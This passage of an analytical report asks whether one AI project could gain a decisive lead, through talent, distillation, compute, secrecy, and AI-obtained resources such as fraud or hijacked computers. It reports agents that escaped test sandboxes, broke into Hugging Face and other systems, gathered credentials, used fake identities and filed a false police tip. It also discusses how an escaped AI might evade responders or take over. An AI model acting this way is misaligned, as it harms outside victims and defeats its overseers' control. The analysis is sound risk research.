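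Researchers who change jobs bring their new employers knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Meta's recovery shows how much a company can gain by hiring. These moves probably favour the leading projects, which can pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method loosely called distillation. This transfers some of the better model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least ten million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates at perhaps 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens to pass on much of R1's ability to smaller models. On a hard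 science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a slightly smaller model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored 33.8%. A copy is therefore usually worse than the original, and it can't put the follower ahead.

Rivals can also rent the leader's model and use it in their own research without learning how it works. But the leader can use the model before anyone else and doesn't pay the retail price.

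Spies can steal a discovery that a project declines to publish or sell. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the United States had used the original. An AI method might be easier to steal and use than a bomb design, because a description could fit on a page and the thief wouldn't need uranium or plutonium. A trained model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte or more, but a thief can use it without repeating the training.

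### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure how fast advances spread by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. They take the best such model's score and count back to the day a closed model first reached it. Raschka uses an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI uses its own index, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a separate set of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared skills in hacking and computer security, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI has done the same in *Open-weight models*.

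| Follower | What the test covers | Date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | General ability | December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | General ability | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
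| Best open-weight models | Computer security | August 2026 | 4–7 | Semafor |
| Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |

The lag depends partly on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, simply because another 29 days had passed. The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse on others, which might explain why lags tend to be longer on less common tests.

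The gap may be growing slowly. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on their developers.

Four months corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index. A company would need about 3.4 times as much effective compute to gain that much, by the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues used. The best open-weight models were therefore clearly behind, but by much less than the tenfold gain in the opening example.

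These figures measure how long it takes before anyone can download a model equal to the leader's. The leader's nearest rivals are other closed companies, which are less far behind than the downloadable models.

### Can copying make up for having fewer chips?

Many of the followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million that year. Yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, according to CAISI (2026).

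Epoch AI asked whether companies with less computing power can keep up with the leaders by using their chips more efficiently. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps these companies more than the leaders. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold.

A poor company could overtake the leaders only by finding better methods first. Having few resources may push it to take risks that a company with a huge training run would avoid. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay for better researchers, and some methods, including the transformer, help more at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of computing power, developed the modern language model and the reasoning model.

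Copying the leaders' methods takes fewer resources than developing them, but it still takes time. Even a company that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't spare them most of the research. This helps correct Barnett's low figures, which count only the experiments reported in the paper introducing a method.

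Epoch AI thinks distillation helps the most. It could let a company reach similar ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough like reasoning.

In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, Kimi K2.5 used an eleventh as much. Methods that improve threefold a year would cut the compute needed by less than half in that time. Distillation, better research or luck must account for the rest, and the data don't show which.

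This analysis is about followers who are short of chips. When a project breaks away through a discovery, its main rivals may have as many chips and lack only the idea. Once they learned it, they could use it in their next training run, as several companies did after o1. A discovery alone therefore gives a shorter lead over rivals with many chips than over rivals with few. The longest lead would go to a project that had both the discovery and many more chips, because rivals who copied the discovery would still be short of chips.

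### What if the leader stops sharing?

All the measured lags compare released models, but the leading companies now have stronger models than those they sell. Raschka notes that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's data include the AI co-mathematician, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 but hadn't released. If a leading company uses each model privately for three months before selling it, and the followers release theirs at once, a measured lag of four months means an actual lag of seven.

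Keeping a model internal also makes it harder to copy. Rivals can't train on its answers or rent it for their research, and they may not know that it exists. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 so quickly partly because OpenAI had publicly shown what o1 could do. If OpenAI had kept o1 for internal use, DeepSeek might still have found the method, but without any hint about which approach to try.

AI companies today have good reasons not to keep their discoveries entirely secret. They need revenue from customers to pay for chips, and they need to attract researchers, who can later leave and take what they know to a rival.

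A project could keep a discovery to itself for longer if AI did the research. It could stop publishing, because it would no longer be competing for staff. It could share its methods with only a few trusted people, and the AIs doing the research couldn't resign and join a competitor. If it already had enough chips and savings, it could also stop selling its best AI.

Secrecy would then fail mainly through theft or independent discovery. Theft would become more rewarding, because whoever stole the model would get both the discovery and the researcher that made it. Independent discovery would become faster, because rivals would also have AI researchers. If those researchers were four months behind the leader's, they might find the same method about four months later. The leader could still win if four months were enough to exploit the method fully, which is Yudkowsky's five-second argument on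 a more realistic timescale.

Conditions in 2026 match only part of Yudkowsky's local scenario. There are few leading projects, and they share less than they once did, but their systems are similar enough that ideas from one project are useful to others. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods that Barnett catalogued for its model, and even this share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. A secret about AI would therefore still be valuable to almost any rival that learned it.

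A project can also withhold training data. For example, users of a coding agent constantly correct its work, and the company that runs it can keep those corrections private. Rivals can't work out this data by reasoning alone, as they might a clever method, so good private data might give a longer lead. Rivals can sometimes recover part of the data by training their own models on the agent's answers, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude.

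Private data stops mattering once rivals can generate better data themselves. A company that owned every expert game of Go ever played would have gained no lasting advantage, because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero produced better games by playing against itself. This approach works where a computer can easily check the result, as in games, mathematics and much of programming. It works less well in medicine or manufacturing, where somebody has to treat the patient or build the product to find out whether the AI was right.

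## Could an AI system obtain the resources by itself?

In every case so far, people produced the gain. Investors paid for Colossus, customers paid Anthropic, and researchers found the new training methods. *Paths to singleton* also considers gains that a capable AI would make by itself, by earning money, stealing it or taking over other people's computers. The AI would need a lot of money or computers. At the price of the New Carlisle data centre, multiplying OpenAI's 2025 computing power by ten would cost nearly $800 billion.

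### Doing people's jobs

The simplest lawful way for an AI to obtain resources is to sell its labour. Hoffman imagines a threshold, or a very narrow range of ability, above which an AI could quickly learn to do any job better and more cheaply than a person. The first project to cross it could compete with most of the world's workers at once.

AI hasn't approached such a threshold evenly. OpenAI's agents are about three times as reliable at monitoring training runs as at writing the code that serves users. But income could jump even if ability rises smoothly, because much of the value may come from automating the last few percent of a job. If AI does 90% of a job, an employee still has to do the other 10%, so each employee can get through at most ten times as much work. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. At 100%, no employee is needed, and the amount of work depends only on the number of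 chips.

The market is big enough. People worldwide earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, and $800 billion is 1.3% of that.

However, a close second project would take away most of the profit. Suppose a person costs $50 an hour and the leader's AI does the same work for $1. Without competitors, the leader could charge $49 and keep $48. Once a rival can do the work for $1.50, the leader can't charge much more than that, and its profit falls to about 50 cents. If the two projects don't have enough chips to serve everybody, prices stay high, but both projects make large profits. Either way, the leader is the only one with the windfall until the rival crosses the threshold, and the leading companies are now a few months apart at most.

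The leader would also run short of chips during those months. Suppose OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents to serve customers, and each chip earned $50,000 a year by doing one person's job. That would bring in about $44 billion a year. To bring in $800 billion, ignoring costs, each chip would have to do the work of 18 people for a year, or 55 people for four months. A fast AI could conceivably do this, but chip owners would see how much a chip could earn and raise their prices, taking part of the windfall.

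Customers also need time, because a company has to give the AI access to its records, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Willing customers can move quickly, as Anthropic's annualized revenue showed when it more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Growth then slowed, and the figure was about $68 billion by the third quarter. Had it kept tripling every quarter, it would have passed $800 billion by the end of the year.

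Regulators could also hold the leader back until its rivals catch up, but recent experience suggests they might be slow. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission asked both companies for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. The largest fine would be 3% of yearly sales, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of sales, which wouldn't deter a project earning hundreds of billions. Rules that already require a licensed doctor, lawyer or engineer would probably restrain the leader better, because they work without anybody having to react.

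### Trading on financial markets

An AI that trades needs far less cooperation than one that does people's jobs, and outsiders might mistake its profits for luck. Hoffman notes that programs already trade at superhuman speed, and suggests there might be a level of ability above which an AI could suddenly beat most human traders.

The AI would have to beat traders who also use good software. In 2014 a member of Grace's reading group argued that an AI would improve its trading strategies faster than a human could, because it could consider more information at once and revise them more quickly. Another member replied that a realistic opponent would be a human working with a narrower AI. The first member agreed, but expected the human's role to shrink. The same member cited a fund run by an AI program that gained 41% in 2009, while the Dow Jones index gained 19%. A third member pointed out that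 the Dow covers only about 30 companies, so beating it proves little, and that such funds were fewer and managed less money than seven years earlier.

A close rival reduces a project's profits from trading even more than its earnings in the labour market. A trader profits from a forecast only until the price reflects it. If two projects see that a share is too cheap, they bid against each other and the price rises before either has bought much. The rival doesn't need an equally good AI, as long as it can spot the same pricing errors.

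Large trades also move prices against the trader. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, probably the most successful trading fund in history, made about $100 billion in its first 30 years. Its managers stopped taking outside money because they couldn't invest much more without lowering their returns. An AI that doubled its money every month would far outperform Medallion, but it would need almost ten months to turn $1 billion into $800 billion. Long before then, other traders would be reluctant to deal with someone who always won, and brokers could close its accounts.

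So trading looks more useful for financing a modest lead than for creating a tenfold one. A project that had made a secret breakthrough might do better by signing long-term contracts for chips before others realized how valuable the chips would become.

### Fraud and hijacked computers

Electronic fraud can be over before banks or regulators react, which makes it the fastest route to money on Hoffman's list. But Hoffman's dilemma still applies. A large theft provokes a response, while a small one gives no unique advantage because other projects could do the same. Even if nobody knows who is responsible, banks could defeat the plan by freezing transfers in general.

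A few known cases give an idea of the scale. The conversions assume that an H100-equivalent costs $50,000, the price at New Carlisle, and that a hijacked home computer is a thousandth as fast as an H100.

| Resource | Size | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI's total at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | 30,000 | 2% |
| All internet-crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 | $16.6 billion | 330,000 | 19% |
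| 911 S5, a network of hijacked computers | 19 million internet addresses | 19,000 | 1% |
| New Carlisle data centre | $35 billion | 700,000 | 40% |
| What OpenAI would have to add for a tenfold gain | Nearly $800 billion | 15.7 million | 900% |

The Bybit theft was the largest known electronic theft at the time. The exchange announced it the same day, and the FBI blamed North Korea within a week. Yet the money would have bought less than 2% of OpenAI's computing power, which is much too little to create a lead. It's therefore not clear that any theft could escape Hoffman's dilemma by being large enough to create a lead but small enough to avoid a response. The thief would also have to buy the chips and wait months for them while investigators looked for the money.

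Taking over hardware directly would avoid that wait. Hoffman suggests that the first general AI with the necessary skills might be well ahead of existing defences and could use personal computers for a long time while their owners were away. It could then use this extra computing power to improve itself and attack better-defended machines.

Hijacked personal computers are a poor substitute for a data centre. The US Justice Department linked the 911 S5 botnet to more than 19 million internet addresses, but criminals had built it over about eight years, so probably far fewer machines were available at any one time. Most home computers also have too little memory to run a leading AI model, and their internet connections are too slow to train one together.

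The chips an AI would want are in data centres, whose owners use or rent out nearly all of them and would notice if many went missing. The easiest chips to misuse might belong to the AI's own developer. One percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the generous estimate for the whole 911 S5 network.

Whether unlawfully obtained resources help an AI's developer depends on who ends up with them. If the AI secretly uses its developer's chips for its own purposes, the developer falls behind its rivals. If it steals from outsiders and its developer keeps the proceeds, a court can seize the developer's offices, bank accounts and data centres. The unlawful routes therefore make more sense for a secret project, a state, or an AI that has escaped its developer's control. An escaped AI would start with almost no hardware, so it would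 first have to catch up with the companies that already have more than a million chips each.

### Would anyone let it keep the gains?

Christiano raised a more general objection in the 2014 discussion, which was that theft can lead to dominance only if the thief is better at stealing than everyone else is at stopping it. Christiano thought AI was better suited to productive work than to war, which also needs a lot of people and equipment. So if a firm became economically dominant, Christiano thought it "significantly more likely" that others would seize its assets by force than that it would start taking the world's resources without serious consequences.

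This objection also applies to the lawful routes. A firm that had lawfully earned $800 billion in a few months by replacing workers would own large data centres in places where it did not control the police. In the 1970s, governments took over many of the oil fields that foreign companies had developed on their territory. Data centres would be about as hard to move, though a firm could copy its software elsewhere.

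Diego Caleiro, another member of the group, thought Christiano's requirement was too demanding. A project might need to control only the right small part of the economy, such as the armies of all northern hemisphere countries. And a thief that steals faster than the world economy grows could eventually own most of what people produce. Caleiro also pointed out that criminals can weaken the response to their crimes. The Italian mafia ran legitimate businesses, controlled parts of the police and broke up cooperation among the rest. An AI might similarly operate under many false identities, so that nobody could hold it responsible for everything it did.

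Caleiro's last argument is the strongest of these, because Hoffman's dilemma assumes that people will respond. If an AI could delay or confuse the people responding, it could steal more before anybody stopped it. But it would have to confuse banks, police forces, rival companies and several governments at once, and each would have a strong reason to share information with the others.

Christiano accepted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared for one. But he expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. The events of 2026 suggest that it has prepared less than he expected.

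### When something the firm already owns becomes more important

Christiano thought another route was more realistic. A company might hold a resource that makes up a tiny part of the world economy, such as capacity for AI research, and that resource might suddenly become the most important one. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources "could find itself with 90%" without stealing, buying or selling anything. It also wouldn't have to wait for deliveries, which slow nearly every other kind of gain.

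For this to happen, the firm's resources would have to become about 90,000 times as valuable relative to everybody else's. If the firm already had 1% of the world's resources, a factor of about 900 would be enough.

The harder requirement is that the firm must own nearly all of the resource that becomes valuable. OpenAI had at most 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, so it would have at most that share if chips suddenly became the only resource that mattered. A rise in the value of chips would not increase its share, because everyone else's chips would become more valuable too. OpenAI also rents nearly all of its chips, so their owners would try to keep the gain for themselves when the contracts ended. To reach 90%, a firm would need something its rivals lacked, such as a secret method that made its own AI researchers far more productive than anyone else's. Its advantage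 would then depend partly on how long it could keep the method secret.

The change also has to be fast and unexpected, because if others see it coming, they buy or build the resource first and its price rises early. Christiano thought the scenario was not too likely, and that clearer communication could make it much less likely. The change would be much less surprising now. Companies are spending close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026 because they expect AI to become far more valuable. They could still be underestimating its future value, but a small firm can no longer quietly collect most of a resource that everyone else ignores.

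### What AI agents took in 2026

Until recently, there was no evidence about whether AI systems would take other people's resources without being told to. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computers during security tests.

The most serious case happened at OpenAI, whose agents were supposed to solve 898 security puzzles while isolated from each other and the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these puzzles, and agents that got stuck found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 of the company's stored secrets.

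According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the tests. But some stopped working on their own puzzles and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. They also pooled the computing power of test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. This behaviour somewhat supports Hoffman's assumption that capable AIs will gather resources whatever their goals, although these agents were badly organised and often got in each other's way.

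Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test instructions wrongly said the models had no internet access. The models obtained passwords and similar credentials, and in the worst case they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, but every way it tried of getting money to pay for one failed, which is far short of obtaining $800 billion.

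Anthropic reported in September that the models in these incidents had kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, had worked alone, and had not hidden evidence. Anthropic's later review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), includes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious.

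The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in one of its tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to persuade people to accept harmful code into a software project. This is a small example of what Caleiro described in 2014.

It often took people a long time to notice:

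- OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this within days. A security alert followed on 27 June, but staff decided that the test could continue. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 10 and 11 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to them on 20 July.
- Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, and the company found it on 24 July, after OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to look. The two victims it could reach by then hadn't noticed anything.
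- On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

People reacted quickly once they understood what was happening. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and OpenAI locked away the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs. A developer can take its chips away from an AI that depends on them much faster than a regulator can open an investigation.

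We can't infer from these cases how much the agents could have taken if they had been trying to get rich or collect hardware. The companies had also switched off some of the safeguards they use in public products. AISI has developed a more direct and informative test called RepliBench, which treats obtaining money or computing power as one of four abilities an AI would need to copy itself and survive on its own. An AI could have that ability and still be nowhere near a tenfold lead, because paying for a few servers is much easier than outbidding OpenAI.

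Slow detection helps an AI that takes resources a little at a time, but the AI would still have to grow very fast. If each of the 41 Hugging Face servers had contained eight H100s, probably a large overestimate, the agents would have had 328 chips. A tenfold gain for OpenAI would take about 48,000 times as many. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months. To reach a tenfold gain in that time, the agents would have had to double their chips every six days and remain unnoticed even when they were using nearly every AI chip in the world.

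## How far ahead would a project have to be?

This report has so far used a tenfold gain as its yardstick, but ten is not a special threshold. A project with ten times its rivals' chips might still be unable to remove those rivals, and the right weapon might let a project with a much smaller lead do so. Some researchers have estimated the necessary lead in months and others as a share of the world economy, and their answers differ a lot.

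### The lead and the length of the takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares a project's time lead with the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to go from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has started. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none of them will get an overwhelming lead. A takeoff of several months could have either outcome.

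To find out how large leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

| Technology | Leader | Follower's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
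| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

So a lag of a few months to a few years seems typical, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The figures depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion only nine months after the first American fusion test, but Bostrom evidently counts the more advanced Soviet bomb of 1955.

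All six technologies needed factories and test sites, so a purely mathematical idea may be a better comparison for an AI method. British intelligence discovered two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. That lead of several years was much longer than the 130 days between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, but the British, unlike OpenAI, didn't sell a product that showed the world what was possible.

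The leading AI companies are closer together than most of the superpowers were. When Grok 4 took the lead in 2025, OpenAI needed about four weeks to match it. By Bostrom's rule, only a takeoff of a few weeks would clearly separate companies this close.

However, a short lead could also be enough in a longer takeoff if most of the progress comes at the end. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. The AI then takes over most of this work and becomes superintelligent in three more months. The leader's AI reaches that point three months before the rival's AI takes over the work. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though both projects were in the takeoff at the same time.

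We can use a growth model from the same book to estimate how much advantage a shorter lead gives. In this model, the AI's capability doubles every 18 months until the AI does half the work of improving itself. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and 17.9 months after the halfway point the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was then. At that time, a rival AI following the same curve six months behind is only 3.8 times as capable as it was at the halfway point. A rival one month behind is 25 times as capable and a rival one week behind about 100 times, so even a week's lead gives a tenfold advantage. The advantages are this large because in this model, as in the α = 2 example earlier, improvements keep getting easier. If they don't, a week's lead gives almost no advantage.

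Bostrom also doubts that catching up always gets easier as the gap grows. A cyclist who rides just behind the leaders is sheltered from the wind, but one who drops too far back loses that shelter. Similarly, a project far enough behind might be unable to use the leader's methods even after stealing them, because those methods depend on tools and chips it doesn't have. The companies that make open-weight models haven't fallen that far behind. They trail by a few months and still copy successfully.

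### Does a project have to outproduce the world?

In Grace's reading group, Christiano measured the necessary lead in money instead of months. He calculated that a billion-dollar project would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, which would let it produce as much as an ordinary project with a budget of $10 trillion. In reply to a comment, he added that this would still be only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

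AI budgets have grown so much since 2014 that the same calculation now gives a very different answer. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. With that budget, Amazon would have to become only about 45 times as productive to reach $10 trillion.

| Budget | Billions of dollars a year | Rise in productivity needed to reach $10 trillion |
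|---|---|---|
| Christiano's example | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| OpenAI's planned spending on computing, 2026 | 50 | 200-fold |
| Amazon's capital spending, 2025 | 128 | 78-fold |
| Amazon's capital spending, 2026 | 220 | 45-fold |
| All companies' spending on AI chips and data centres, 2026 | about 1,000 | 10-fold |

The factor of 45 is too low for two reasons. Amazon's $220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites, and most of its data centres serve customers, some of whom are rival AI projects, so OpenAI's factor of 200 is a fairer figure for a single project. The world economy has also grown. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts it at $123.6 trillion, compared with roughly $80 trillion in 2014. A project would now need about $15 trillion, or 70 times Amazon's budget, to reach the same share as in Christiano's example, and 560 times Amazon's budget to match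 the whole world economy.

Companies also can't keep increasing their budgets at this rate. According to D'Innocenzio, Amazon's free cash flow over the year to September was minus $42.4 billion, so it is already spending more cash than it brings in.

Even a 45-fold advantage would be far larger than any current lead. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by the equivalent of about a 3.4-fold difference in effective compute. Effective compute isn't the same as productivity, but nothing suggests that any company gets 45 times as much out of each dollar as its rivals do.

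The more basic objection is that you don't have to outproduce people to control them. Caleiro, for example, suggested that a project might need only the northern hemisphere's armies. Caleiro also pointed out that a singleton might only block a few kinds of change, which takes less power than running the world.

Christiano's comparison with the world's militaries partly answers the first point, because the world spent about $2.7 trillion on them in 2024, 12 times Amazon's budget. Matching that spending for one year wouldn't be enough, since armies use weapons that governments have bought over decades. But a project that could hack those weapons, or persuade the people who command them, wouldn't have to match the spending.

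Economic size is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the lead a project would need. One commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that an AI with more than half of the world's output could probably take over by direct military force. Amazon would have to become about 280 times as productive to reach that share. A project that could win through persuasion, hacking or a new weapon would need a smaller lead, though nobody knows how much smaller.

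### Could a few months be enough in a gradual takeoff?

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo gave a chance of at least 30% that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. People usually cite this kind of gradual change as a reason to doubt that one project could break away.

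Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were useless against those of 1860, for example, and Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast.

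A project might get such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. It can use everything others publish as well as its own secret discoveries, while each rival can use only public work and its own discoveries. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Investors or a parent company could fund the project in the meantime, as Google did for DeepMind.

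In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader's one-year advantage narrows to six months midway through the takeoff. The essay equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which seems to be a mistake. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, so the takeoff would have to be at least 60 times as fast for this lead to reach the 30-year threshold.

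The historical premise is also weaker than it looks. Readers objected that the Europe of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough oil or steel to keep Germany's 1939 tanks running. In 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan against opponents whose heavier weapons dated mostly from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States won the battles easily but didn't get the political result it wanted. Kokotajlo also based the 30 years on countries that were already a large part of the world. A company with Amazon's budget would have to double in size about nine times to match the world economy, so it would presumably need a longer lead.

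Waiting would also be harder to finance now. In 2019 DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year. A leader that stopped selling its AI today might have to find hundreds of billions of dollars, unless a government paid.

#### The mistake

In January 2021, Kokotajlo reviewed the essay and wrote, "My original argument was wrong." His reason, separate from these objections, was that the essay had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of secret ideas a project has and by the time its rival needs to catch up.

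Suppose a follower finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the follower lacks. The leader is three years ahead. If research then speeds up tenfold for everybody, the follower can find those 300 ideas in less than four months.

| | Before the speed-up | After a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower gains each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time lead from 300 secret ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years |
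| Time lead needed for a decisive advantage | 30 years | 3 years |
| Secret ideas needed for a decisive advantage | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The last two rows use Kokotajlo's assumption that the time lead a project needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. That is correct, but the time lead that the leader's secrets provide shrinks in the same proportion. A three-year lead is fairly common today and would be decisive after the speed-up, but a project that is three years ahead today has only a tenth of the secret ideas it would need to be three years ahead then. The review compares gaining the rest to turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

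The leader's stock of secrets can grow as research speeds up, so the outcome depends on where new ideas come from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, they are like two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A three-year lead would likewise stay at three years, and the original argument would work.

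Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which speeds up both projects equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

#### The repaired argument

In the improved version, Kokotajlo still claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that leads of this size are reasonably common. But Kokotajlo is no longer confident that a project could keep such a lead for several years. The leader would still have some advantages, because a reputation as the best attracts talent and investment, large companies can lobby for rules that hold back competitors, and more users provide more data. These advantages would have to be very strong, though, to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead.

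In the discussion below the review, Kokotajlo wrote that the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite conclusion, since an advantage becomes less likely as more projects share in the takeoff. Kokotajlo still guessed, without a model, that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain such an advantage. OpenAI had 28% of the five leading projects' computing power at the end of 2025. Its share of the relevant research may be different, because methods also come from universities and from companies outside the five, but a share of 30% isn't absurd.

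Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could take it over through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. By then Kokotajlo had become less interested in decisive advantages than in points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome even though nobody yet dominates.

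### Small forces that conquered empires

The usual example of a winner that started out small is the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which Kokotajlo (2020) describes in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell a little over two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting.

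Members of Grace's reading group had already argued about these cases in 2014. One objected that the Spanish won partly because they accidentally brought diseases they were immune to. Another pointed out that far more than a few hundred people were fighting, because many local rebels joined the Spanish. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish were around 1% of the force.

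Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish conquerors' allies make the precedent more relevant, because an AI could advise one side in a human war and somehow be in charge when it ended, without having to fight humanity with robots. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo at first conceded, when considering the role of disease, that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

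Afonso de Albuquerque, the third conqueror in the essay, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from plague or civil war. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some opponents had more cannons. But the plan was to control trade from a few strategic ports, and Portugal never ruled India or Persia. His conquests are evidence that a small force can take valuable positions from larger powers, but that is much less than a decisive advantage.

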